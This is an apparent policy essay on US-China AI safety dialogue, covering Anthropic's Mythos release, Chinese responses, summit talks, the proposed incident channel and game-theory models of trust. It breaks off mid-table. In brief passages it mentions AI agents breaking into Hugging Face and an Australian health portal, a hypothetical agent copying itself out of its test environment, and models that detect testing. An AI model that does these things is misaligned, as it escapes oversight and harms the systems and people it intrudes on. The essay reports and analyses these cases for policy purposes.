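Anthropic presented its limited release of Mythos as responsible stewardship, and many observers accepted that the danger was real. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* compares the handling of Mythos to that of a high-risk industrial system, or even sensitive military technology. In the United States, MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) cites the concerns behind the limited release as a reason for the American and Chinese governments to resume talks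 on AI risk.

Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, is less generous in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). She accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but describes the restricted release as a claim to the moral high ground as well as an act of stewardship.

Dong starts with who judges the model, arguing that the standards for classifying Mythos as a frontier system with potentially catastrophic risks come mainly from American institutions, which wrote them for American products. When someone then certifies the model as safe to release, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer assessed it alone. She adds that access to the model follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

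She concludes that some safety terms, including "responsible scaling" and "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), now double as tools of industrial policy. In her view, these terms shield certain firms, control access to markets and give export controls "a respectable name". The most relevant export controls here are American limits on selling advanced chips to China. She writes that when the same words describe a real danger and justify shutting out a competitor, it is difficult to tell which purpose they serve.

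Dong's complaint about secrecy is fair, since the American government has kept the details of its own vetting confidential. Her claim about geopolitical camps is more doubtful. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a collection of short essays, Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and did not get it. But the European Union's cybersecurity agency also waited weeks for an invitation, although most EU countries are American allies. Anthropic seems to have trusted very few people at first, even in allied countries.

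Dong does not name any export control that was based on a safety case, and she does not ask the same questions about China's own pre-release reviews, whose results regulators do not publish. The later public release is consistent with Anthropic's account, but a company that wanted publicity first and sales later might have done the same.

Other Chinese readers took Mythos mainly as a warning. In May an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, cited it as evidence that AI is advancing fast and that managing its risks has become a global issue, according to a summary in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. ChinaFile's contributor also describes Chinese security firms worrying that they had nothing comparable to respond with. Zhou Hongyi, founder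 of the security company 360, predicted that the winners would be those who led in building "a new generation of offensive and defensive systems".

People who ask for access to a model or try to match it presumably believe it can do roughly what its developer says. The Chinese dispute with Anthropic is therefore mostly about motive and exclusion, with little disagreement about the danger.

If Chinese regulators adopt the limits on overseas access that ChinaTalk described, they could cite security as the reason. American officials would then have to interpret a similar restriction themselves, and they would have the same reasons as Dong to suspect industrial policy.

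### Why each capital discounts the other's evidence

Dong also says that neither government finds the other's evidence convincing, and that each one's doubt reinforces the other's. Beijing cannot separate the results of evaluations that depend on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington finds little reassurance in China's open safety pledges, however sincere, because no outsider has verified them.

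If she is right, more evidence of the same kind will not help much. Another report from Anthropic would meet the same objection in Beijing as the last one, because Anthropic wrote it, and another pledge from a Chinese industry alliance would be no more persuasive in Washington.

Her colleague Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, puts more weight on rivalry. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that officials judge any proposal for cooperation first by whether it gives the other side an advantage. She thinks both countries understand the risks but doubt whether the other will act with restraint. The officials' test applies zero-sum reasoning to a mixed-motive situation, since an official who asks only whether a proposal helps the rival will reject some that help both countries.

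Xiao also sees a cultural difference, in that Western security specialists expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a condition for starting. If so, Beijing could see an American offer of inspections first and trust later as a demand that China take the larger risk up front. But Dong, at the same centre, writes that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, and Xiao recommends limited exchanges about accidents and safety principles without waiting for trust. The difference is at most a tendency, and Chinese specialists disagree about it.

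### Chinese replies to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the world to slow AI development until people understood the risks better, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports a hostile Chinese response. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests. The state newspaper China Daily called the three men's appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, saw a "Cold War playbook".

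All three responses dispute the Americans' sincerity, but none denies that AI is dangerous. Global Times warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

Some of the suspicion has a factual basis. China Daily complained that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that in the same week the White House was considering a meeting with AI executives alongside its summit with Xi, and that an official said the Chinese would not be invited.

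The Foreign Ministry's doubt about the American companies is convenient for China, but people with no stake in China's AI industry share it. Four days before Guo spoke, Thorbecke, a technology columnist for Bloomberg, wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that Silicon Valley should tone down "the fearmongering" if it did not intend to act on its warnings. In *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke later called "pace the frontier", the slogan of Amodei's proposal, an "incredibly hollow phrase".

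Thorbecke's first column also reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Washington has already used "national security" to justify blacklists and chip controls, and Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials fear it will use "AI safety" the same way.

Chinese academics make this objection in a way that leaves more room for agreement. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods with the Americans, but she rejects China "being folded passively" into review frameworks that the United States alone has defined.

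Liu Chong, who heads a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, made the most specific proposal just after the September summit. He wants the two countries to agree on what their terms mean before they negotiate rules, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post. They would need a common view of how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training.

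He starts with terms for a practical reason. Suppose an AI agent being tested copies itself to a computer outside its test environment, and an engineer deletes the copy within a minute. One country may call this an incident and the other a successful test of its safeguards. If each then announces that it had no incidents this year, the two statements mean different things, and an official who finds out about the copy may conclude that the other side lied.

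Liu does not expect either country to share its core technology or model parameters, or to adopt the other's industrial policy. He advises against fixed red lines because the technology moves too fast, and prefers responses that tighten as the risk grows. He wants the two countries to maintain a minimum of joint risk management even if the competition gets worse.

He asks for more from the American side than from his own. He argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed, which worries outsiders. This is partly reasonable, since outsiders can at least inspect an open-weight model. But Chinese companies have gaps in disclosure that open weights do not fill. Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year.

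### What people at Chinese laboratories say

Chinese laboratories rarely comment officially on American safety claims, but some of their staff comment personally. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a widely shared personal blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published in September. Liu wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and he wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

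In the post, Liu objects to what he expects Anthropic to do with its power. He does not dispute any of the company's test results, and no test score could resolve his objection. Commenters mostly agreed with him, and some called Amodei's warnings alarmist. By 18 September, DeepSeek had neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it, so the post is evidence of one researcher's opinion and a receptive audience, not of the company's position.

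Liu also gives the same reason as American developers for carrying on. He writes that if he slowed down, other companies would build the models anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

Some Chinese engineers think the American fears are premature. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that to some people at China's top laboratories the apocalypse feels like a "first-world problem", because their models still trail the American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that people at American laboratories may "see more dangerous things". If so, Chinese engineers could believe that the Americans are sincerely frightened and still see no reason to stop.

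Qian added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating effects on society, questioning their competence or habits. Their employers seem to be paying more attention. In an article for Foreign Policy, which CISS republished in September, Xiao wrote that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie had recently stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment when discussing AI that matches human abilities. Xiao was arguing for cooperation, and such remarks are weak evidence until their companies publish more test results.

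### American arguments about China

On the American side, the usual argument is that safety has to wait because of China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports hearing from people in the industry that America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but that it cannot unless China does, and China will not. Many of these people had first told him that they were not experts on China.

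In September President Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, and the Los Angeles Times reports that he was worried regulation would cede ground to China. On paper, China's rules are no lighter than America's, which weakens that argument. China requires registration and testing, while the American review is voluntary. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they did not dramatically slow innovation (Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*).

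A narrower version of Trump's worry is more defensible. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, says that China's rules generally target political and social risks, so they may not cover the dangers that most worry American officials. It is wrong to say that China has no restrictions on AI, but there is a better case that it has no proven way to restrain the most dangerous capabilities, and much the same could be said of Washington.

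Trump's own account of the race also weakens the argument. In May he told an interviewer that America was "leading China by a lot", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. With a lead that large, America should be able to spend a few weeks testing before each release without losing its lead.

Chan gives a different reason why China might refuse to slow down. American companies worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise. Chinese companies work on this too, but because they have less computing power, they think the critical moment is still far off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree. A refusal may therefore reflect a different estimate of when the danger will arrive, which new evidence could change, rather than indifference to it.

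Amodei's position is harder for Chinese readers to accept than Trump's, because he asks for global cooperation but also wants America to stay ahead. Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek, says that Global Times found a "hidden agenda" in Amodei's September essay, pointing to recommendations that would cut China off from advanced American hardware and know-how.

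The two aims are compatible for someone who believes, as Amodei does, that democracies should control a technology this powerful. A country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead, and chip controls lengthen the lead. ChinaTalk's writer explained this view to a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI, and he was baffled that there was nothing more to it. In the writer's experience, analysts in Beijing use company balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what Americans do, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs.

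Even if Amodei is sincere, his proposal would not appeal to China. CAISI estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. If both countries agreed to work at half speed, Chinese developers would need sixteen months to reach the level that American developers have today, so an equal slowdown would prolong the American lead. The Chinese editorials may therefore be right about the effect of Amodei's plan even if they are wrong about his motives.

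### The copying accusations

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A ChinaFile contributor writes that Chinese laboratories do this "to some degree" and depend on Silicon Valley in many other ways, including for their idea of what counts as the frontier.

Copying matters to safety claims in two ways. A company that broke another's terms of service to get its data, and then denied it, would be hard to trust about its testing. That is a judgement about character, and it can make an American official doubt claims unrelated to copying. Distillation may also pass on a model's abilities without all of its safeguards, a technical question that testers can investigate by examining the model.

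The Chinese reply focuses on American motives. People's Daily Online (2026) lists Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms "illegally" obtained its data among attempts to revive the "China threat" narrative. Li Yan of CICIR told the outlet that Americans exaggerate the threat to justify containment and rally allies. The article offers no evidence about whether the firms obtained the data.

The article does give a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's complaint. It cites the American journalist Taylor Lorenz, who reported in May that an organisation called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to pay online influencers to promote American AI and portray China's as a threat. Someone who knows about that campaign may well see the complaint as more of the same. But the article wrongly treats a rival's interest in making an accusation as proof that the accusation is false.

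### Confidence without trust

Sheehan thinks the two governments can learn from each other without deciding whether to trust each other. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would talk to share useful safety methods and to see what the other was doing. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

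Without such talks, Sheehan argues, leaders on both sides will assume that the other is neglecting safety to win the race. The talks should build each side's confidence that the other understands the technology and its risks, not confidence in the other's intentions. If Chinese officials say that they take a danger "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans cannot simply believe them, but Sheehan says that a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the danger.

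Competence is harder to fake in conversation than good intentions are. In an invented example, an American expert asks how a Chinese laboratory distinguishes a model that is safe from one that has only recognised that it is being tested. Someone who has run such tests can describe the attempts that failed and the results nobody could explain, while someone with only a prepared statement will soon struggle with follow-up questions.

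This method also proves less, because a laboratory may know how to test a model and still release it after a bad result, and skilled testers are better able to hide bad results. Sheehan admits that understanding does not guarantee action, and he would combine what officials learn in the talks with an analysis of the other side's interests. The method also depends on who attends, since a diplomat's silence on a technical question reveals little about what the engineers at home know.

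Sheehan would share some safety techniques even with an adversary. He thinks Americans would probably want China to use a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He accepts the small gain in capability because an accident in China could harm Americans too, whereas someone who saw the contest as zero-sum would refuse to share the method.

He would not let China trade safety measures for looser chip controls, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want chips, partly because a half-hearted concession will not produce real safety work. A promise made in exchange for chips would also be weak evidence of how seriously China took the danger. Liu Chong would also keep safety separate from technological competition, which is encouraging. But critics quoted in ChinaFile expect Beijing to use talks as a cover for complaining about export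 controls. They cite what they call its long record of dissembling, from military communications to arms control.

Top American officials have a different objection, according to the Los Angeles Times. They doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Sheehan's plan avoids this problem because it does not require an agreement, but it also leaves both countries free to ignore what they learn.

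### Public statements and private beliefs

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a warning about AI on 12 September. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that it accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. The official may have had intelligence to support this, or may have wanted to strengthen the case for talks, since Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate.

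Readers disagreed about what worried Chen. The Los Angeles Times described a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. Thorbecke noticed that he never mentioned human extinction and that his top concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could damage. In Vesti's account, the danger was hostile forces using foreign models to spread harmful messages. The disagreement matters because the United States shares the risk of AI escaping everyone's control and so has a reason to cooperate on it, but would itself be the source of the threat if Chen fears American models in American hands.

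In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more explicit warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The warning did not call for slowing down, and others may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Qiushi is aimed mainly at Party officials, so the warning is less likely to be a diplomatic performance than a speech at an international conference, though the journal's editors know that foreigners translate it.

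Outsiders also choose which statements to notice. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, collects warnings from Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao, who said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it has as much reason to look for hopeful signs as supporters of chip controls have to look for bad ones. Yao's remark is good evidence that a leading Chinese scientist is worried, but it is not good evidence that China's leaders are.

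A reader also cannot tell from the text alone whether a stated doubt is sincere, tactical or both. The Foreign Ministry would have had reason to attack Amodei's proposal whether or not it believed him, because a slowdown would have left China behind. American officials who say that nobody could verify a deal may be right, but they may also not want one.

How people respond to evidence is a better sign of whether they mean what they say. The Trump administration opposed restrictions on frontier developers in 2025, then moved towards reviewing their models after Mythos, which suggests that its alarm was real. If Anthropic let a Chinese institute test Mythos, and Chinese officials still dismissed the restrictions as containment without examining the results, their doubts would look tactical. So would the doubts of American officials who kept calling Chinese pledges unverifiable after turning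 down a chance to verify them.

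## The record of US-China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI risk face to face. What they proposed, accepted and refused in these talks is better evidence of their views than an editorial, because a negotiator has to respond to the other side. The talks are private, so outsiders know them from readouts (the short accounts governments publish after a meeting) and from interviews with participants.

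### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

When President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in 2023, they held their countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that Washington and Beijing needed an emergency line for AI, like the red telephones of the Cold War. The Americans thought this interest was genuine, and the two governments authorised talks between officials for the following year. Xi risked little by supporting the idea, since an emergency line would not limit what Chinese companies build.

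American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and was quickly disappointed. The Chinese delegation dismissed the American concern about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. The Americans were in effect asking the Chinese to believe that the American fear of losing control of AI was sincere and unrelated to the chip controls. The Chinese evidently did not believe this, or did not think it mattered much.

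Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also said they were less preoccupied than Americans with AI that matches human abilities across the board, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. A frightening new model could persuade a negotiator who simply finds the danger remote, but not one who suspects a trap.

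Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese officials were so uninterested. He says Chinese engineers follow American AI closely, and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different path. Some in Washington therefore expected China to cite its lag and ask for concessions, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Sullivan and Remler both served the government whose export controls the Chinese were complaining about, and no Chinese participant has given a comparable account.

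The choice of delegates may also have contributed to the failure. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says a technology director from the National Security Council and an acting State Department envoy led the American side. China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania instead of its arms-control department. The roadmap says technical expertise was sorely lacking in Geneva. Chinese diplomats who called runaway AI theoretical may have had nobody with them who had tested for it.

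In Lima that November, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but a country could use AI to spot missile launches and still leave the decision to fire to a person.

The Lima statement required very little trust from either side. Neither had to give up anything it was known to want, and the statement included no way to check compliance. Still, Beijing accepted an American-backed limit on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Sullivan's account. The limit applied equally to both countries and did not affect chips or commercial models. Chinese officials may be suspicious mainly of limits that would weigh more heavily on whichever country is behind.

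Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem very interested. The Geneva channel did not continue under the new administration.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had revived the idea of an emergency line and prompted quiet discussions about it. A senior American official said Washington wanted to use the leaders' meeting to open the conversation but had not decided how formal the channel would be.

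Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on AI governance, because they believed the first country to reach the most advanced AI would take everything.

After the summit, Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result. Washington had still not announced it after Trump's June executive order, Asia Society noted, so Chinese officials had to guess whether the Americans intended to hold it. Asia Society takes the silence as an early sign that the American government was not organised for such talks, though it may also have reflected reluctance.

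Beijing also had reasons unrelated to AI risk for wanting a dialogue. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Xi appeared to want to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A friendly agreement on AI would help him do so even if he thought the danger was exaggerated.

### The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September

In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal left out chip export controls, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The state news agency Xinhua called the discussions "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US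 teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

Trump then lowered expectations by saying, on the day of Xi's visit to the White House, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The leaders did agree to set up the incident channel, according to the White House's account (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue restricts AI research, so both were consistent with Trump's remark.

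The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Reuters reported that China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term. In November Trump said that Xi liked the term too, but in Xinhua's account of their meeting, Xi talked about artificial intelligence.

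The difference is small, but it shows that the White House may describe an agreement more generously than the Chinese text does, which matters when the only account comes from an American official. The term "super intelligence" is also ambiguous. Outside the Trump administration, it usually means AI far more capable than people, so a promise about it could cover today's chatbots or only systems that nobody has built yet.

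### Bessent's speech and the chip restrictions

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

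The exchange of testing methods was the most ambitious part, because it would give each side some basis for judging the other's safety claims. Asia Society suggests it could start with chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, since neither country wants those abilities to spread. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so the American side has experience. Cyber tests would be more sensitive, partly because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure.

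Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad, and the new rules were meant to prevent this. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the aim was to stop China from training frontier models. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen three days after the restrictions.

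Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026) reports that Bessent said his own department had drafted and directed the rules with the National Security Council. So he was in charge of both the AI dialogue and the restrictions. He sees no conflict, because he thinks America's lead is itself a protection. But a Chinese official who already suspected a trap would have seen confirmation in safety talks and chip limits coming from the same office in the same month.

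The rules also strained an understanding reached under the 2025 trade truce, that the Trump administration would hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of critical minerals from China. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly, so each side could accuse the other of breaking its word first. That dispute gives them little reason to trust each other's promises about AI, which would be harder to check than shipments of rare earths.

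China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi met Trump at the airport, which no Chinese leader had done for a visitor in nearly fifty years. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing blamed the restrictions on divisions within the administration and needed Trump's goodwill to stop more of them. The restrictions did not prevent the meeting or a Chinese pledge to cooperate more on AI. They may have made the Chinese less willing to discuss specifics, but no public account shows this.

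### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In Xinhua's account of the 19 November meeting, which Global Times (2026) carried, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The Chinese readout also included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

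The American claims went further. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. He added that they had not discussed a definition, and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Back in Washington on 20 November, he promised "some joint guardrails, the two of us". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ, points out that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

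Bessent made the claim about military AI in a television interview that day. A Reuters report on AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

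News reports trace the guardrails and the military commitment to these interviews and Trump's press conference, not to a text that both governments published. The closest Chinese wording is Xi's sentence about human control, which covers all AI but does not mention armed forces. Human control could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that someone can switch the system off. Bessent may have accurately described a real understanding, but a Chinese official could later deny it without contradicting Xi's sentence.

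The same summit produced a firmer kind of commitment on nuclear weapons, a public statement that anyone can quote back to the three governments that made it. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia released a declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

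It is less clear whether the dialogue due to meet by November did so. The American broadcaster VOA had expected a round of talks at or around the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI, but the accounts in The Straits Times, Global Times and KJZZ do not mention a separate session of officials or any exchange of testing methods. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the November round, or officials may have met without publicity.

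### Shared danger, competition and other motives

The obvious explanation is that a shared danger opened the talks and competition limited what they could cover. The return to talks in 2026 fits the first part of this explanation well. The Trump administration had shown little interest in an AI dialogue, but within weeks of Mythos's appearance in April, officials were discussing an emergency line and citing the model as their reason. By September, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had caused another scare by breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face.

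The earlier talks fit this explanation less well. The Woodside meeting took place more than two years before Mythos, and in Geneva the Chinese delegates declined to discuss the danger when the Americans raised it. A danger does not lead both sides to hold talks if only one takes it seriously, so the explanation works only if Chinese officials changed their minds, or at least their priorities, between 2024 and 2026.

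Plenty of evidence suggests that competition limited the content of the talks. The Chinese turned to export controls in Geneva, and in September the Americans offered a warning line but no restrictions. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails then because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

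At his press conference on 20 November, Trump promised joint guardrails but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. If he is right, the Americans are treating AI as a mixed-motive situation, but on terms that Beijing has reason to dislike.

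Weak institutions, as well as competition, may explain why the agreements contained so little. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that can both judge a frontier model and act on the judgement. CAISI can test models but cannot stop their release. The Treasury has influence with the president, but it has a small staff and little experience with AI. In Beijing, many agencies claim a role, but none has clear authority to evaluate models. Even if the two governments had trusted each other, they might have agreed to little more than further talks.

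The leaders' personal and trade motives also make it harder to tell why the talks began. The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations and was led by the same officials. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so Xi had good reason to please Trump in Shenzhen. Trump wanted successes to announce from his summits, and he was under pressure at home over technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director. Both men would therefore have had reason to make friendly announcements about AI at summits even if neither feared an accident.

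The alarm over Mythos, the truce and the state visit coincided in May 2026, so nobody can measure their separate effects. The 2025 truce did not bring a new AI dialogue, which suggests that trade motives were not enough without the alarm. Biden and Xi reached the Lima agreement without the warmth that Trump and Xi display, so personal rapport was not necessary for every agreement. These comparisons help only a little, because AI was much more capable in 2026 than in 2024 or 2025, and the American government had changed. To separate the causes, a researcher would need several cases in which alarms and summits occurred independently, and there have not yet been enough.

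### What the incident channel lacks

The two countries need to agree on which incidents warrant a call on an incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

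These thresholds would lead to different results in real cases. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, and this would not meet Triolo's test because it happened in a third country. Without an agreed threshold, one government could stay silent about an event that the other considers serious, and each could believe it had kept its word.

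Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Reporting an accident means admitting a failure at home, while reporting an attack may amount to an accusation. Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, but most events will be less clear-cut, and officials would have to decide how far up to report them.

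Each government can also warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The White House accord of September does not require this. China's policy on agents asks developers to detect and block improper behaviour, which is different from reporting it to the state in time to warn Washington. Triolo adds that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work from existing safety institutes or new regulators.

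The third gap is the lack of protection for sensitive information, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on closing it. Suppose an American AI agent gets into a Chinese power company through a software flaw that nobody knew about. A warning detailed enough to help Chinese engineers find the problem would also reveal the flaw to Chinese intelligence, along with what the newest American model can do. American companies may not have fixed the flaw yet, but if Washington waits until they have, the warning may come too late to prevent a blackout.

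An agreement could limit who sees a warning and what they may use it for, though the sender would have to trust the recipient to obey those limits. Until the two governments settle this, officials on both sides will be tempted to call late or leave out details, and neither side will be able to assume that nothing has gone wrong just because the other hasn't called.

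## Formal models of when to believe a rival

An official who hears nothing on the incident channel has to estimate how likely the rival would have been to call if it had something to report. Game theorists study this kind of judgement with formal models, in which each side has a few possible actions, a payoff for each outcome and some belief about the other side. An American official can use such a model to work out how far a piece of evidence should change their belief about Beijing's sincerity, and whether their decision depends on that belief at all. The model can't establish whether Beijing is in fact sincere.

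### The security dilemma

Two states that only want to be safe can still become rivals. The standard explanation, from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes how this can start a spiral in which each side responds to the other's precautions with its own, and relations get worse even though neither side wanted a fight.

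The chip controls could work this way. If China responds by trying harder to catch up, the Americans have a new reason to worry about their lead.

Jervis thought the dilemma was milder, and cooperation easier, when states had little to lose from being exploited and little to gain from exploiting the other side. He thought it also helped if defence was easier than attack, and if outsiders could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The last condition is hard to meet with AI. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker, so outsiders can't tell from its abilities alone what its owner wants it for.

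*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a school of theorists, called offensive realists, who think states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. Their opponents think a well-meaning state can often prove itself by doing something that a hostile state would lose too much by doing.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

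A general safety pledge is usually cheap talk, because a government can make one easily whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal has to hurt an insincere government more than a sincere one, so spending a lot of money is not enough. A lavish summit costs both kinds of government about the same, so it reveals little about whether the host is sincere. A developer loses little by letting a foreign institute test its model if its safety report is accurate, but it loses a lot if it made the report up.

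Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change an official's belief about a rival. Suppose the official thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the rival is sincere, meaning it will take the care it promises. The rival then either makes a general pledge or agrees to an independent test with published results. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the rival does | Sincere rivals who would do it | Insincere rivals who would do it | Belief before | Belief after |
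|---|---|---|---|---|
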